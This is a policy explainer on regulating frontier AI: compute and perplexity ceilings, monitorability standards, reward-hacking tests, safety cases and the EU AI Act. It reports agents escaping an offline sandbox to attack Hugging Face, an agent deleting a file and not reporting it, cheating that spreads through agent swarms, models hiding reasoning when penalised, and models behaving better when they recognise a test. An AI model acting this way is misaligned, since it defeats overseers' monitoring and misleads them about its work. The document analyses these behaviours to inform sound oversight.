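The main obstacle to an audit is secrecy. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they measured success. Stella Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune that companies avoid revealing their pretraining methods for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. The removed documents also form a collection of dangerous text, so an auditor would have to read them under tight security, probably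 on the developer's premises.

A regulator that decides what models may not learn could misuse that power. A 2026 paper, also titled *Position*, warns that the filters developers build for safety can also suppress historical events or political viewpoints. Limiting the rule to a short, public list of weapons topics would reduce that danger, and any addition should require a public decision. The documents a filter removed would have to stay secret, so the public would depend on the auditor to report whether any of them fell outside the list.

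## Should there be a ceiling on how capable or general an AI may be?

Filtering keeps a few topics out of a model but leaves its other abilities intact. Some people would set a ceiling on overall capability, or on certain combinations of abilities, until developers know how to control more powerful systems. A ceiling could work even if nobody can tell what goals a model has, because a weak enough system couldn't escape control even if it tried.

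### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He thinks the danger comes from combining three properties. Autonomy is the ability to pursue goals without supervision, generality is the range of tasks a system can do, and intelligence is how well it does them. Aguirre uses AGI, normally short for artificial general intelligence, to mean "autonomous general intelligence", a system high in all three. Such a system could replace people instead of helping them, and would be hard to control.

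Aguirre prefers systems that lack at least one of these properties. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well, but it can do nothing else and takes no actions. A driverless car acts by itself, but only on roads. A chatbot with no access to other software can discuss almost anything, but a person has to carry out its advice.

Lack of autonomy is the weakest of these barriers, because anyone who can connect a capable chatbot to a command line can turn it into an agent in an afternoon. Narrowness is harder to undo, since adding software around a protein model won't enable it to run a business. But a narrow system can still be dangerous in its own field, for instance by helping someone design a virus. Aguirre's distinction is therefore more useful against loss of control than against misuse.

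### A cap on computing power

Chapter 8 of Aguirre's online essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) separates AI that governments should prohibit from AI they should manage. The prohibition would mainly cover a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It needs a definition precise enough to enforce, and "high autonomy" is too vague, so Aguirre would limit computing power instead. No one could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations (single steps of arithmetic, known as FLOPs) or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Systems below both limits would face stricter rules the more of three properties they had (autonomy, generality and intelligence).

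Software is easy to copy and change, but the chips that train large models are scarce and hard to make, and an auditor can count the computations they perform. Aguirre compares them to enriched uranium. Unlike uranium, chips can also help enforce the rule. Each chip could carry a list of the chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster. Alternatively, it could stop after a licensed amount of computation until a regulator renewed the licence.

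Computing power is only a rough guide to capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A system that needs 10²⁸ operations today, ten times Aguirre's limit, would then fit under the limit in just over two years.

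Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, often far fewer. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these included models that advanced the state of the art. Aguirre's cap is at least ten times higher, so it would have allowed all of these models.

A regulator could lower the cap each year, but would need to know how quickly training methods were improving. McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate how much computing power Anthropic uses, so outsiders would probably struggle to set the right cap. The pace may also change abruptly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, partly because of work done by AI. A fixed cap would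 still prevent a developer from combining those advances with a hundred times more hardware, but it would not hold capability at a particular level.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits that rise

OpenAI proposed a different kind of ceiling in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist quoted above, suggested that developers agree on shared safety standards informed by how well their models predict text. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

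The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would depend on how well the AI could be monitored. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, adds that Pachocki wants better monitoring tools, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, and common methods for developers to check one another's safety claims.

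The proposal lacks the details that would make it binding. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A limit that moves only when someone produces evidence is still a limit, so Downes (2026) goes too far in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, by calling the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But the proposal doesn't rule anything out until developers agree on a number for the limit and on what counts as evidence.

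Another problem is that a developer must show that its safeguards will work on a model above the threshold before it has trained one, so the evidence has to come from weaker models. That evidence may be a poor guide, because a model's properties can change a lot in one generation, as GPT-6 Astra's leap in unwritten reasoning showed. Small steps between thresholds would reduce this risk but require more frequent stops.

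### How perplexity works

If a model gave the word that actually occurs a probability of p, its surprise, measured in bits, is −log₂ p. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise over the N words of a test text:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p

Suppose a text has four words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4.

| Word | Probability the model gave it | Surprise |
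|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| 4 | 1/4 | 2 bits |

The total is 8 bits and the average is 2, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Developers usually report the average surprise, called log-perplexity or loss, and use natural logarithms instead of bits. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows the calculation for GPT-2. In these units, the example above has a loss of about 1.39. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and Pachocki reports that breakthrough results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. If these scores use natural logarithms, the three models' perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

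The differences apply to every word or word fragment, so even small ones add up. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 over a text of 1,000 fragments multiplies the probability the model gives the whole text by e¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Earlier research gives some support to such thresholds. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level. But the models shared the same training text, tokenization method and general design, unlike models from competing companies.

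### Why two companies' scores are hard to compare

A model's score depends on the test text. Computer code is easier to predict than poetry because it follows strict rules and is repetitive. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code. Other companies can't test their models on that code unless OpenAI shares it, and if OpenAI published it, the code could end up in their training data and be partly memorised. A common limit would therefore need one test text for all companies, kept secret by an independent body.

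The score also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. The model in the example gave its four words a combined probability of 1/256. If another model gives the same passage the same probability but splits it into eight tokens, its average surprise is 1 bit instead of 2, and its perplexity is 2 instead of 4, although it predicts the passage no better. Dividing the total surprise by the number of characters removes this distortion. For a 20-character passage, both models score 0.4 bits per character.

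*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for GPT-4o splitting words differently from GPT-4. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the amount of test text is small.

### Anthropic's reply

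On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

One is that loss measures only pretraining and misses what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

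| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differed in capability despite nearly identical losses, scoring 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate the minimum a model can do rather than the maximum.

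These examples are from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled. By thezvi's reading of the curve, GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, but loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Perplexity may therefore have tracked progress better since then. It still wouldn't work as a limit, because a perplexity cap would make pretraining stand still, and the earlier period shows how much developers can gain when that happens.

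Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A company could change its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. One crude method would be to flatten the model's probabilities. If a model gives the right word 90% and a wrong one 10%, flattening these to 75% and 25% raises the loss on that word from 0.15 to 0.42 bits, but the model still ranks the right word first. An inspector could undo this by rescaling the probabilities. Changes to the training itself, such as ending it with text very unlike the test text, would be harder to detect and correct.

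The last drawback is that a rule restricting only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to cause misalignment. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments, or sets of tasks with automatic scoring, for this kind of training. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the time spent waiting at the limit to find better training methods.

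How serious the shift would be depends partly on cost. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord argues that reinforcement learning extracts far less information from each hour of computing than pretraining, because a model may work through a long problem and get back only a single score. Companies have accepted that inefficiency before. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without that training.

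A perplexity cap might also have a benefit that counts against Kaplan's conclusion. It might push companies towards smaller models that think for longer, which OpenAI found easier to monitor. The industry could then end up with models that have worse goals but more visible reasoning. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how reliable the monitoring is, and nobody has tested it.

### Computing power, perplexity or tasks

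Kaplan would combine several measures, including a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports on how much of the company's research AI performs. Each type of trigger has a different weakness.

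| | Computing power | Perplexity | Performance on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer knows the result | Before training | During pretraining | After training |
| What it misses | Better training methods | Gains from reinforcement learning and software tools | Abilities outside the tests |
| Likely way around it | Train more efficiently | Worsen the score without weakening the model | Underperform on the tests |

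Task-based tests come closest to measuring the danger, because they can include hacking or evading a monitor. But they can only be run once the model exists, and by then it may already have done harm during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Their scores are also less exact than they look. Epoch AI estimates o3's score at 147, with a 90% confidence range from about 145 to 148.5, so it would be unclear whether o3 had passed a threshold of 146.

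Unlike a cap on computing power, a perplexity limit accounts for improvements in training methods. A company that learns to train twice as efficiently can build a more capable model under the same compute cap, but it would only reach a perplexity limit sooner. A METR employee quoted by thezvi prefers perplexity for this reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

Neither number, however, measures a model's ability relative to people's, which is what OpenAI says it wants to limit. Language models surpassed people at guessing the next word years ago, long before they could do most human jobs. To learn how far ahead an AI is, a regulator would need tests of real tasks that people also attempt.

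A workable rule would therefore probably use more than one trigger. Computing power or perplexity could decide which training runs need inspection while there is still time to stop them, and task-based tests could decide whether the finished model may go into use. The rule would also have to cover use inside the company, because a ceiling that applied only at release would not cover unreleased models. Anthropic's curve includes three of these, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the latest scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable released model.

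### Benefits lost below the ceiling

Ceilings also stop developers from building useful systems. Altman and Brockman mention new treatments for disease, faster science and defence against cyberattacks, and think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". On OpenAI's figures, a limit of 0.80 would have excluded the model at 0.76 that began to produce breakthroughs in mathematics. It might also have prevented dangerous abilities that came with better prediction, but a limit on a single number can't block those abilities without blocking useful ones too. Slower progress would also hold back some safety work, such as the machine-written proofs that make software harder to attack.

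Aguirre argues that people can get most of what they want from AI through powerful tools that are narrow or stay under close human direction. This is convincing for predicting protein shapes, which a specialised system already does, but less so for the mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026, which came from general models working for long periods with little supervision. Nobody knows whether a set of narrow tools would have found the same proofs.

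The loss is smaller if the ceiling rises as safety research advances, because most of the benefits would be delayed instead of lost, though a patient who needs a drug this year would be no better off. A company waiting at the limit would have a strong reason to fund that research, but also a strong reason to argue that its existing safeguards were good enough. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin, and it wants shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind.

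### Harm below the ceiling

A model well below the ceiling can still do damage. A protein model that might help someone design a virus can be far too small for a ceiling aimed at superintelligence to cover, and a ceiling low enough to cover it would outlaw much of ordinary computing research. A ceiling therefore has to be combined with limits on particular kinds of knowledge.

The number of agents matters as well as the ability of each one, as the joint attack by hundreds of agents on Hugging Face showed. A limit on perplexity or training would treat one copy of a model and a thousand copies alike. Aguirre's limit on operations per second could restrict a large group, but only if the rule counted all the agents together. If it counted each one separately, a company could stay within the limit by dividing the work among more agents.

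## How would a design recommendation become a testable standard?

A recommendation such as OpenAI's rising ceiling cannot bind a developer until someone decides what to measure, where to set the limit and who checks compliance. The advice that a model's reasoning must stay readable is a useful example because researchers from competing companies support it in general terms.

### Seven decisions

The drafter starts with the hazard, in this case an agent that carries out a harmful plan without its overseers noticing. Writing the hazard into the standard keeps the rule from staying in force after it is no longer needed, because a regulator could later accept a tool that reads plans directly from the network if it worked as well.

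Next, the standard must define the feature it requires, in this case readable reasoning. "Readable" could refer to the model's original reasoning or to the tidy summary that some products show their users, and only the original is much use to a monitor. The definition must also specify who should be able to read the reasoning. A specialist with an hour to spare may understand text that an automated monitor can't, but in practice the monitor does most of the reading. A workable definition might be that a specified monitor can tell from the original text whether the model is planning certain kinds of harm.

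The obvious measure is the share of planted cases that the monitor catches, alongside the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags. The threshold should follow from how much harm the regulator will tolerate:

unnoticed attempts per year = attempts per year × (1 − share caught)

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents make 20 serious attempts a year and the regulator will tolerate two going undetected. The monitor then has to catch 90%. That threshold must rise if attempts become more common or more damaging. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI has similarly warned that more capable models could do more harm and be harder to catch even if the rate of cheating stays constant.

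The test procedure must specify the tasks, the instructions, the tools and the number of cases. With 100 planted cases, the monitor must catch at least 96 for a regulator to be 95% confident that its true detection rate is above 90%. With 1,000 cases, catching about 92% is enough.

Someone also has to judge the results, including whether an odd run counts as misbehaviour. If the developer chooses and pays the judge, the judge has a reason to be lenient.

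The last decision is how to revise the standard. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, point out that legislation usually takes longest to change, and that technical standards can also be slow because the bodies that write them need consensus. One sensible division would be to define the hazard in legislation, set the threshold in an agency's regulations and specify the test procedure in a technical standard. A standards body dominated by industry may write an easy test, so the regulator should keep the power to decide whether passing the test counts as obeying the law.

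### One recommendation in three forms

The same advice leads to very different rules depending on whether it becomes a design, performance or process standard.

| Form | Possible wording | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The model may use at most 120 layers of computation between one written word and the next. Only written words may pass from the last layer back to the first. No program that scores the model in training may see its reasoning. | The model's code, the training code and records, and whether they belong to the model that customers use |
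| Performance | On unpublished tests, a specified monitor must catch at least 90% of planted misbehaviour and wrongly flag at most 1% of honest runs. | The results of tests that the auditor runs, and whether the company uses the same monitor after release |
| Process | Before any major change to architecture or training, the developer must assess the effect on readability, record its decision and name a responsible executive. | Whether the assessments came before the decisions, used real measurements and ever changed a plan |

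A company could meet the design standard and still end up with a model nobody can monitor, because wider layers or better pretraining let a network do more within the same 120 layers.

To pass the performance standard, a company could train on tests that resemble the auditor's. The planted cases might also be too narrow. If they all involve rigged software tests, a score of 95% is weak evidence that the monitor would notice an agent planning to steal passwords.

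The process standard is the easiest to satisfy without reducing risk. A company could find that a new architecture will make its model's reasoning unreadable, record that the gain in speed is worth it, get an executive's signature, and still comply fully. Korbak and colleagues advise developers to consider monitorability in each such decision. If made a standard, that advice would be roughly this kind of rule. An auditor could check whether plans changed after an assessment, but a company whose plans never changed may have planned carefully from the start.

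A regulator can reduce some of these weaknesses by combining the forms. For example, a model that has never lost reward for what it wrote is less likely to have learned to disguise its reasoning, so the design rule about scoring makes the performance test more trustworthy.

### When each form works

Process standards have the longest record in industries where companies face different hazards. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) studied them in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and concluded that they can work well when firms differ a lot and regulators find it hard to monitor results. A fish cannery and a bakery need different precautions, and the people who run each one know its equipment better than an inspector does. By the same reasoning, a design standard is suitable when firms are similar and the regulator knows what works, and a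 performance standard is suitable when results are easy to measure.

Process standards are best suited to industries where the results that matter are hard to monitor and firms differ widely. AI meets only the first condition. The leading developers are few and build similar models in similar ways, so a single design rule would suit them better than it would suit thousands of food factories. Coglianese and Lazer also found that process rules involve regulators at several stages of production and leave it unclear what counts as "good management", so a government that chose such rules because it lacked expertise might still need a great deal of it.

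Schuett and colleagues consider how specific a requirement should be. Requirements range from principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", to rules that prescribe an exact test. Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer and don't require the regulator to know the right answer, but enforcing them costs more. They recommend starting mainly with principles, watching closely how developers apply them, urgently building up regulators' expertise, and writing more specific rules over time.

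One proposal would make a requirement highly specific only if people understand the risk well and know what behaviour reduces it. By that test, keeping a model's reasoning away from its scorer is a reasonable candidate for a rule, because an OpenAI experiment showed that penalising a model for bad thoughts can teach it to hide them. A limit of 120 layers would fail the test because nobody knows whether 120 layers are safer than 150.

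Their advice to start with principles assumes, among other things, that developers' interests diverge from the public's and that regulators have little expertise or information. By their own account, diverging interests favour either specific rules or much closer oversight. The two assumptions fit together badly, because a vague principle and a weak regulator would leave a self-interested company free to decide what safety means. The advice therefore works only if governments build up that expertise. A government that won't would do better with a few narrow rules that it can check.

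### Would a design standard freeze the technology?

Schuett and colleagues gave the example of a specific rule requiring developers to fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. The method was common practice in 2024. A law requiring it would have outlawed Scientist AI, whose training must not reward answers for their effect on people. It would also have mandated a method that Bengio partly blames for giving models goals.

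The nuclear industry has had this problem too. American regulators at first imposed detailed requirements on power plants, but from the 1990s they moved towards broader principles because the requirements had failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island and were widely seen as too burdensome. They at least started out knowing more than the industry, since the military had developed the technology. As Schuett and colleagues note, AI regulators have no such advantage.

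These examples are a strong argument against prescribing a method, but a weaker one against prohibiting a single dangerous feature. A ban on letting the scorer see a model's reasoning leaves developers free to use any other training method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Prohibitions can still become obsolete, since a ban on passing internal numbers back through the network would block latent reasoning even if someone learned to read those numbers reliably. The regulator could give the ban an expiry date, or exempt any developer who showed that its alternative was at least as easy to monitor. For developers who used the exemption, the rule would become a performance standard.

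### Results that nobody can measure

The main argument for design standards is that a performance standard needs a result to measure, and nobody can wait for a catastrophe. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating high-risk AI, suggests one in 100,000 as an illustrative limit on the risk of widespread loss of control. If p is the highest acceptable probability of failure per trial, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets it takes about

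n = 3/p

independent trials without a failure. For one in 100,000, that is 300,000 trials, and no one could safely run even one in which the catastrophe was really possible.

A performance standard for loss of control must measure something milder, such as how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and assume that it is related to loss of control. A brake test for cars needs no such assumption, because it measures stopping distance, which is the result that matters.

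Design standards also assume that the required feature prevents the harm. They have an advantage only where people can explain how it does so and check that it is present. An agent on a computer with no connection to any other cannot break into a company's servers, whatever its goals, and establishing this doesn't take 300,000 trials. But somebody must confirm that the computer has no such connection. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a sandbox that was meant to be offline.

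The argument from rare catastrophes supports isolation more than a limit on layers, because a model can hide a plan within 120 layers. For most proposed designs, the link between the feature and the harm is still uncertain, so a regulator also needs performance tests, even imperfect ones.

### What a cheating rate can support

The security company Gray Swan published one such measure in December 2026, the reward-hacking test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test gives agents 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. In one scenario, according to Faisal, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%.

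A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. A company choosing an agent for unsupervised work has good reason to prefer the first model, and a regulator could use the test to keep the worst performers out of sensitive jobs. The results also show that developers can build agents that rarely cheat on this test, so it would be possible to meet a strict limit.

Smaller differences are less reliable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. If the legal limit were 5%, the model would pass even though its true rate might be well above that. A standard could instead require the top of the interval to be below 5%, and Opus 5.5 would then fail unless more tests lowered the top of its interval enough. Running the same 25 scenarios more times would make the result more precise only for those scenarios, so the auditor would also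 need new scenarios.

The cheating rate also depends heavily on the test. NIST, the American standards institute, had found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from a cybersecurity benchmark. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating. Stricter instructions reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. A company could therefore pass or fail because of a few sentences in the prompt, so a standard would have to test models with the instructions that customers' agents normally receive.

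Auditors must also be able to recognise cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge was highly effective at this in unambiguous cases. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its monitor's counts as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on judgement by building shortcuts into its tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This makes the count more objective, but the software may miss shortcuts that the agent invents.

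A low rate of cheating in tests of a single agent may not hold for a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Companies increasingly run agents in teams, so a standard based only on tests of single agents would miss much of the danger.

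No one can convert 0.8% into a probability of catastrophe either. Cheating on small tasks may be a warning sign, since Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. But a model that respects storage limits could still resist shutdown or be easy for outsiders to manipulate. In Gray Swan's tests of hidden malicious instructions, some of Google's newest models were among the most resistant, although they had cheated more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

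### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Schuett and colleagues cite the scandal as an example of a company gaming specific rules. Volkswagen's engineers had to program the deception, whereas an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

*Affirmative safety* warned in 2024 that models could sometimes tell when they were being tested, and that more powerful models would probably be better at it. A model that behaves better in tests than in real work will get a misleadingly low score for bad behavior.

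Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests, never cheats on those, and behaves on the others as it does in real use. Then

measured rate = (1 − r) × real rate

If r were 90%, GPT-6.2 Astra's measured rate of 0.8% would mean a real rate of 8%, which is what Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored. Recognition alone could therefore account for the difference between the two models, though there is no evidence that it does. The measured rate could also be too high. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that reason openly about fooling the grader, and such an agent might cheat more in a test than in real work.

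Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This prevents models from memorising them, but a model can still recognise that a situation is artificial without having seen it before. Engineers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars on the road, and the closest equivalent for AI is auditing a sample of real work. Such an audit raises privacy problems and comes too late to inform the decision to release a model. Before release, an auditor could build tests from records of real use, as ShutdownMod's researchers did, and discard any that a model can distinguish from the originals.

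Another possibility is to look inside the model. *Affirmative safety* proposes a way to test whether a developer's tools are good enough for this. Someone would prepare, say, 100 models, an unknown number of which had learned to disobey whenever they inferred that nobody was watching. The developer would have to identify those models using only situations in which all 100 behaved identically. Passing would be useful evidence, although deception that researchers create deliberately may be easier to find than deception that arises by itself.

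### Making the developer argue for safety

A developer can also combine evidence from designs, tests and procedures in a safety case, which must argue that the outcome is safe enough. Safety cases spread in industries such as energy and transport, where companies had traditionally shown that a product was safe by following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question this approach, because the rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of the whole system. In a safety case, compliance with a design rule can support the argument but is not enough on its own.

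It has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues illustrate with a sketch for an imaginary model.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | A model with a trillion parameters, available online to anyone with a free account, with an AI assistant that reports suspected misuse to staff |
| Objective | Less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more |
| Argument | The model is not capable enough to cause such an event, because it stays below a set of capability limits chosen with expert advice |
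| Evidence | The experts' findings, test results, a report from outside testers and a forecast of how far users could improve the model |

The sketch allows for a year of improvements in how people use the model and for some further training. Beyond that, the developer must prepare a new case.

*Affirmative safety* would make something like this compulsory. A regulator would set a maximum risk for each type of harm, and a developer would have to show that its work stayed below those limits before building or releasing a high-risk system. The system would count as unsafe until the developer had made its case, so the regulator would not have to find a fault. Evidence could come from the model's behaviour, its internal workings or the way the developer built it. Design constraints would mostly count as the last kind of evidence. The law might not require readable reasoning or filtered training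 data, but a developer that had them could make its case more easily.

The example's argument that a model is too weak to do the harm gets less plausible as models improve. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) expect developers to argue next that controls would stop a dangerous model, then that the model is trustworthy, and eventually that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. In March 2024 they ranked arguments based on a model's written reasoning among the best available, but AISI and OpenAI later found that such reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide.

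### Where a safety case is weakest

A safety case covers only the dangers that its writers thought of. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, recommended replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that reviewers would concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a risk case against each AI system and argue it in front of the regulator. This should help, because people search harder for flaws when they are paid to find them, but both sides could still overlook the same danger.

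Testing can also miss an input that causes disaster if it is too rare to appear in tests but common enough to turn up among millions of users. Together, those users will also put more effort into breaking the safeguards than any test team can. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers assess each part of a system separately and then examine how the parts interact. Vaid's results suggest that the second step may matter more for teams of agents. It is also harder, because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of agents.

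The numerical objective is often the least credible part. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument in the example is wrong, and that the annual risk would then be one in 1,000. That alone contributes an annual risk of one in 100,000, a hundred times the objective of one in ten million. To meet the objective, the developer would have to be almost certain of its reasoning about a technology that is only a few years old. A regulator that applied the objective literally would have to refuse every highly capable model. If it approved them anyway, it would be relying on a figure that nobody could defend.

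Critics therefore say that safety cases create false assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work, though most practitioners think they do. Safety cases seem more useful for exposing a bad argument than for establishing that a probability is tiny. For instance, a reviewer can see that a company's whole case depends on a monitor nobody has tested on teams of agents, and withhold approval until someone tests it.

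Clymer and colleagues would turn parts of the assessment into hard standards wherever possible, as aviation does by specifying how accurately a navigation system must locate an aircraft. Safety cases could help regulators identify which parts are ready to become standards. If developers had kept the model's reasoning hidden from its scorer in every case that survived a hostile review, a regulator would have good grounds to make that a rule, and developers could no longer argue for an exception.

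## What do existing laws and official standards ask of AI design?

No law yet requires developers to keep a model's reasoning hidden from the program that scores it. Most AI rules in late 2026 are process standards, under which companies assess risks, write down a plan and report incidents. The EU's AI Act regulates design most extensively, but its main design duties do not apply yet.

### Designing risk out under the AI Act

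The AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024, applies those duties to "high-risk" systems. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management among the high-risk uses. AI used as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift, also counts as high-risk.

The European Commission's amended text of *Article 9* ranks safety measures in order of preference. A provider, the company that develops the system, must first eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". It must then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and give information to the organisations that use the system. Safety engineers use a similar order in chemical plants, and the article turns a version of Kletz's principle into law.

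Read strictly, the duty could require an AI for a power grid to recommend schedules and leave the switching to people, since this is technically feasible and removes some of the danger. But Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through design, development or technical information, and the remaining risk need only be "judged to be acceptable", initially by the provider. Lawmakers softened an earlier draft that would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible.

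Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined in advance. This has the form of a performance standard, except that the provider sets the threshold. The grid company could choose a failure rate of one in 1,000 or one in a million, as long as it could defend the choice as appropriate to the system's purpose.

*Article 14* is more specific and requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to spot anomalies, override the system's output, and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. For a grid, a safe state probably means that a backup controller takes over.

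The article covers the stop button but not whether the AI has a reason to keep people from pressing it. A regulator might argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee an AI that has such a reason. That seems a fair reading, but no case has tested it.

No case could have done so, because the EU postponed both articles in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, instead of August 2026, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems with a listed use that are already on the market by 2 December 2027 are generally exempt until somebody substantially modifies them. The Omnibus also reduced the number of AI Act duties that apply to machinery, such as factory robots.

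Whether either article applies depends on what a system is for, so a very capable agent can fall outside both. Whatever their start date, the articles would probably not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing those agents internally and had not put them on the market for a high-risk use.

### A ban that depends on safeguards

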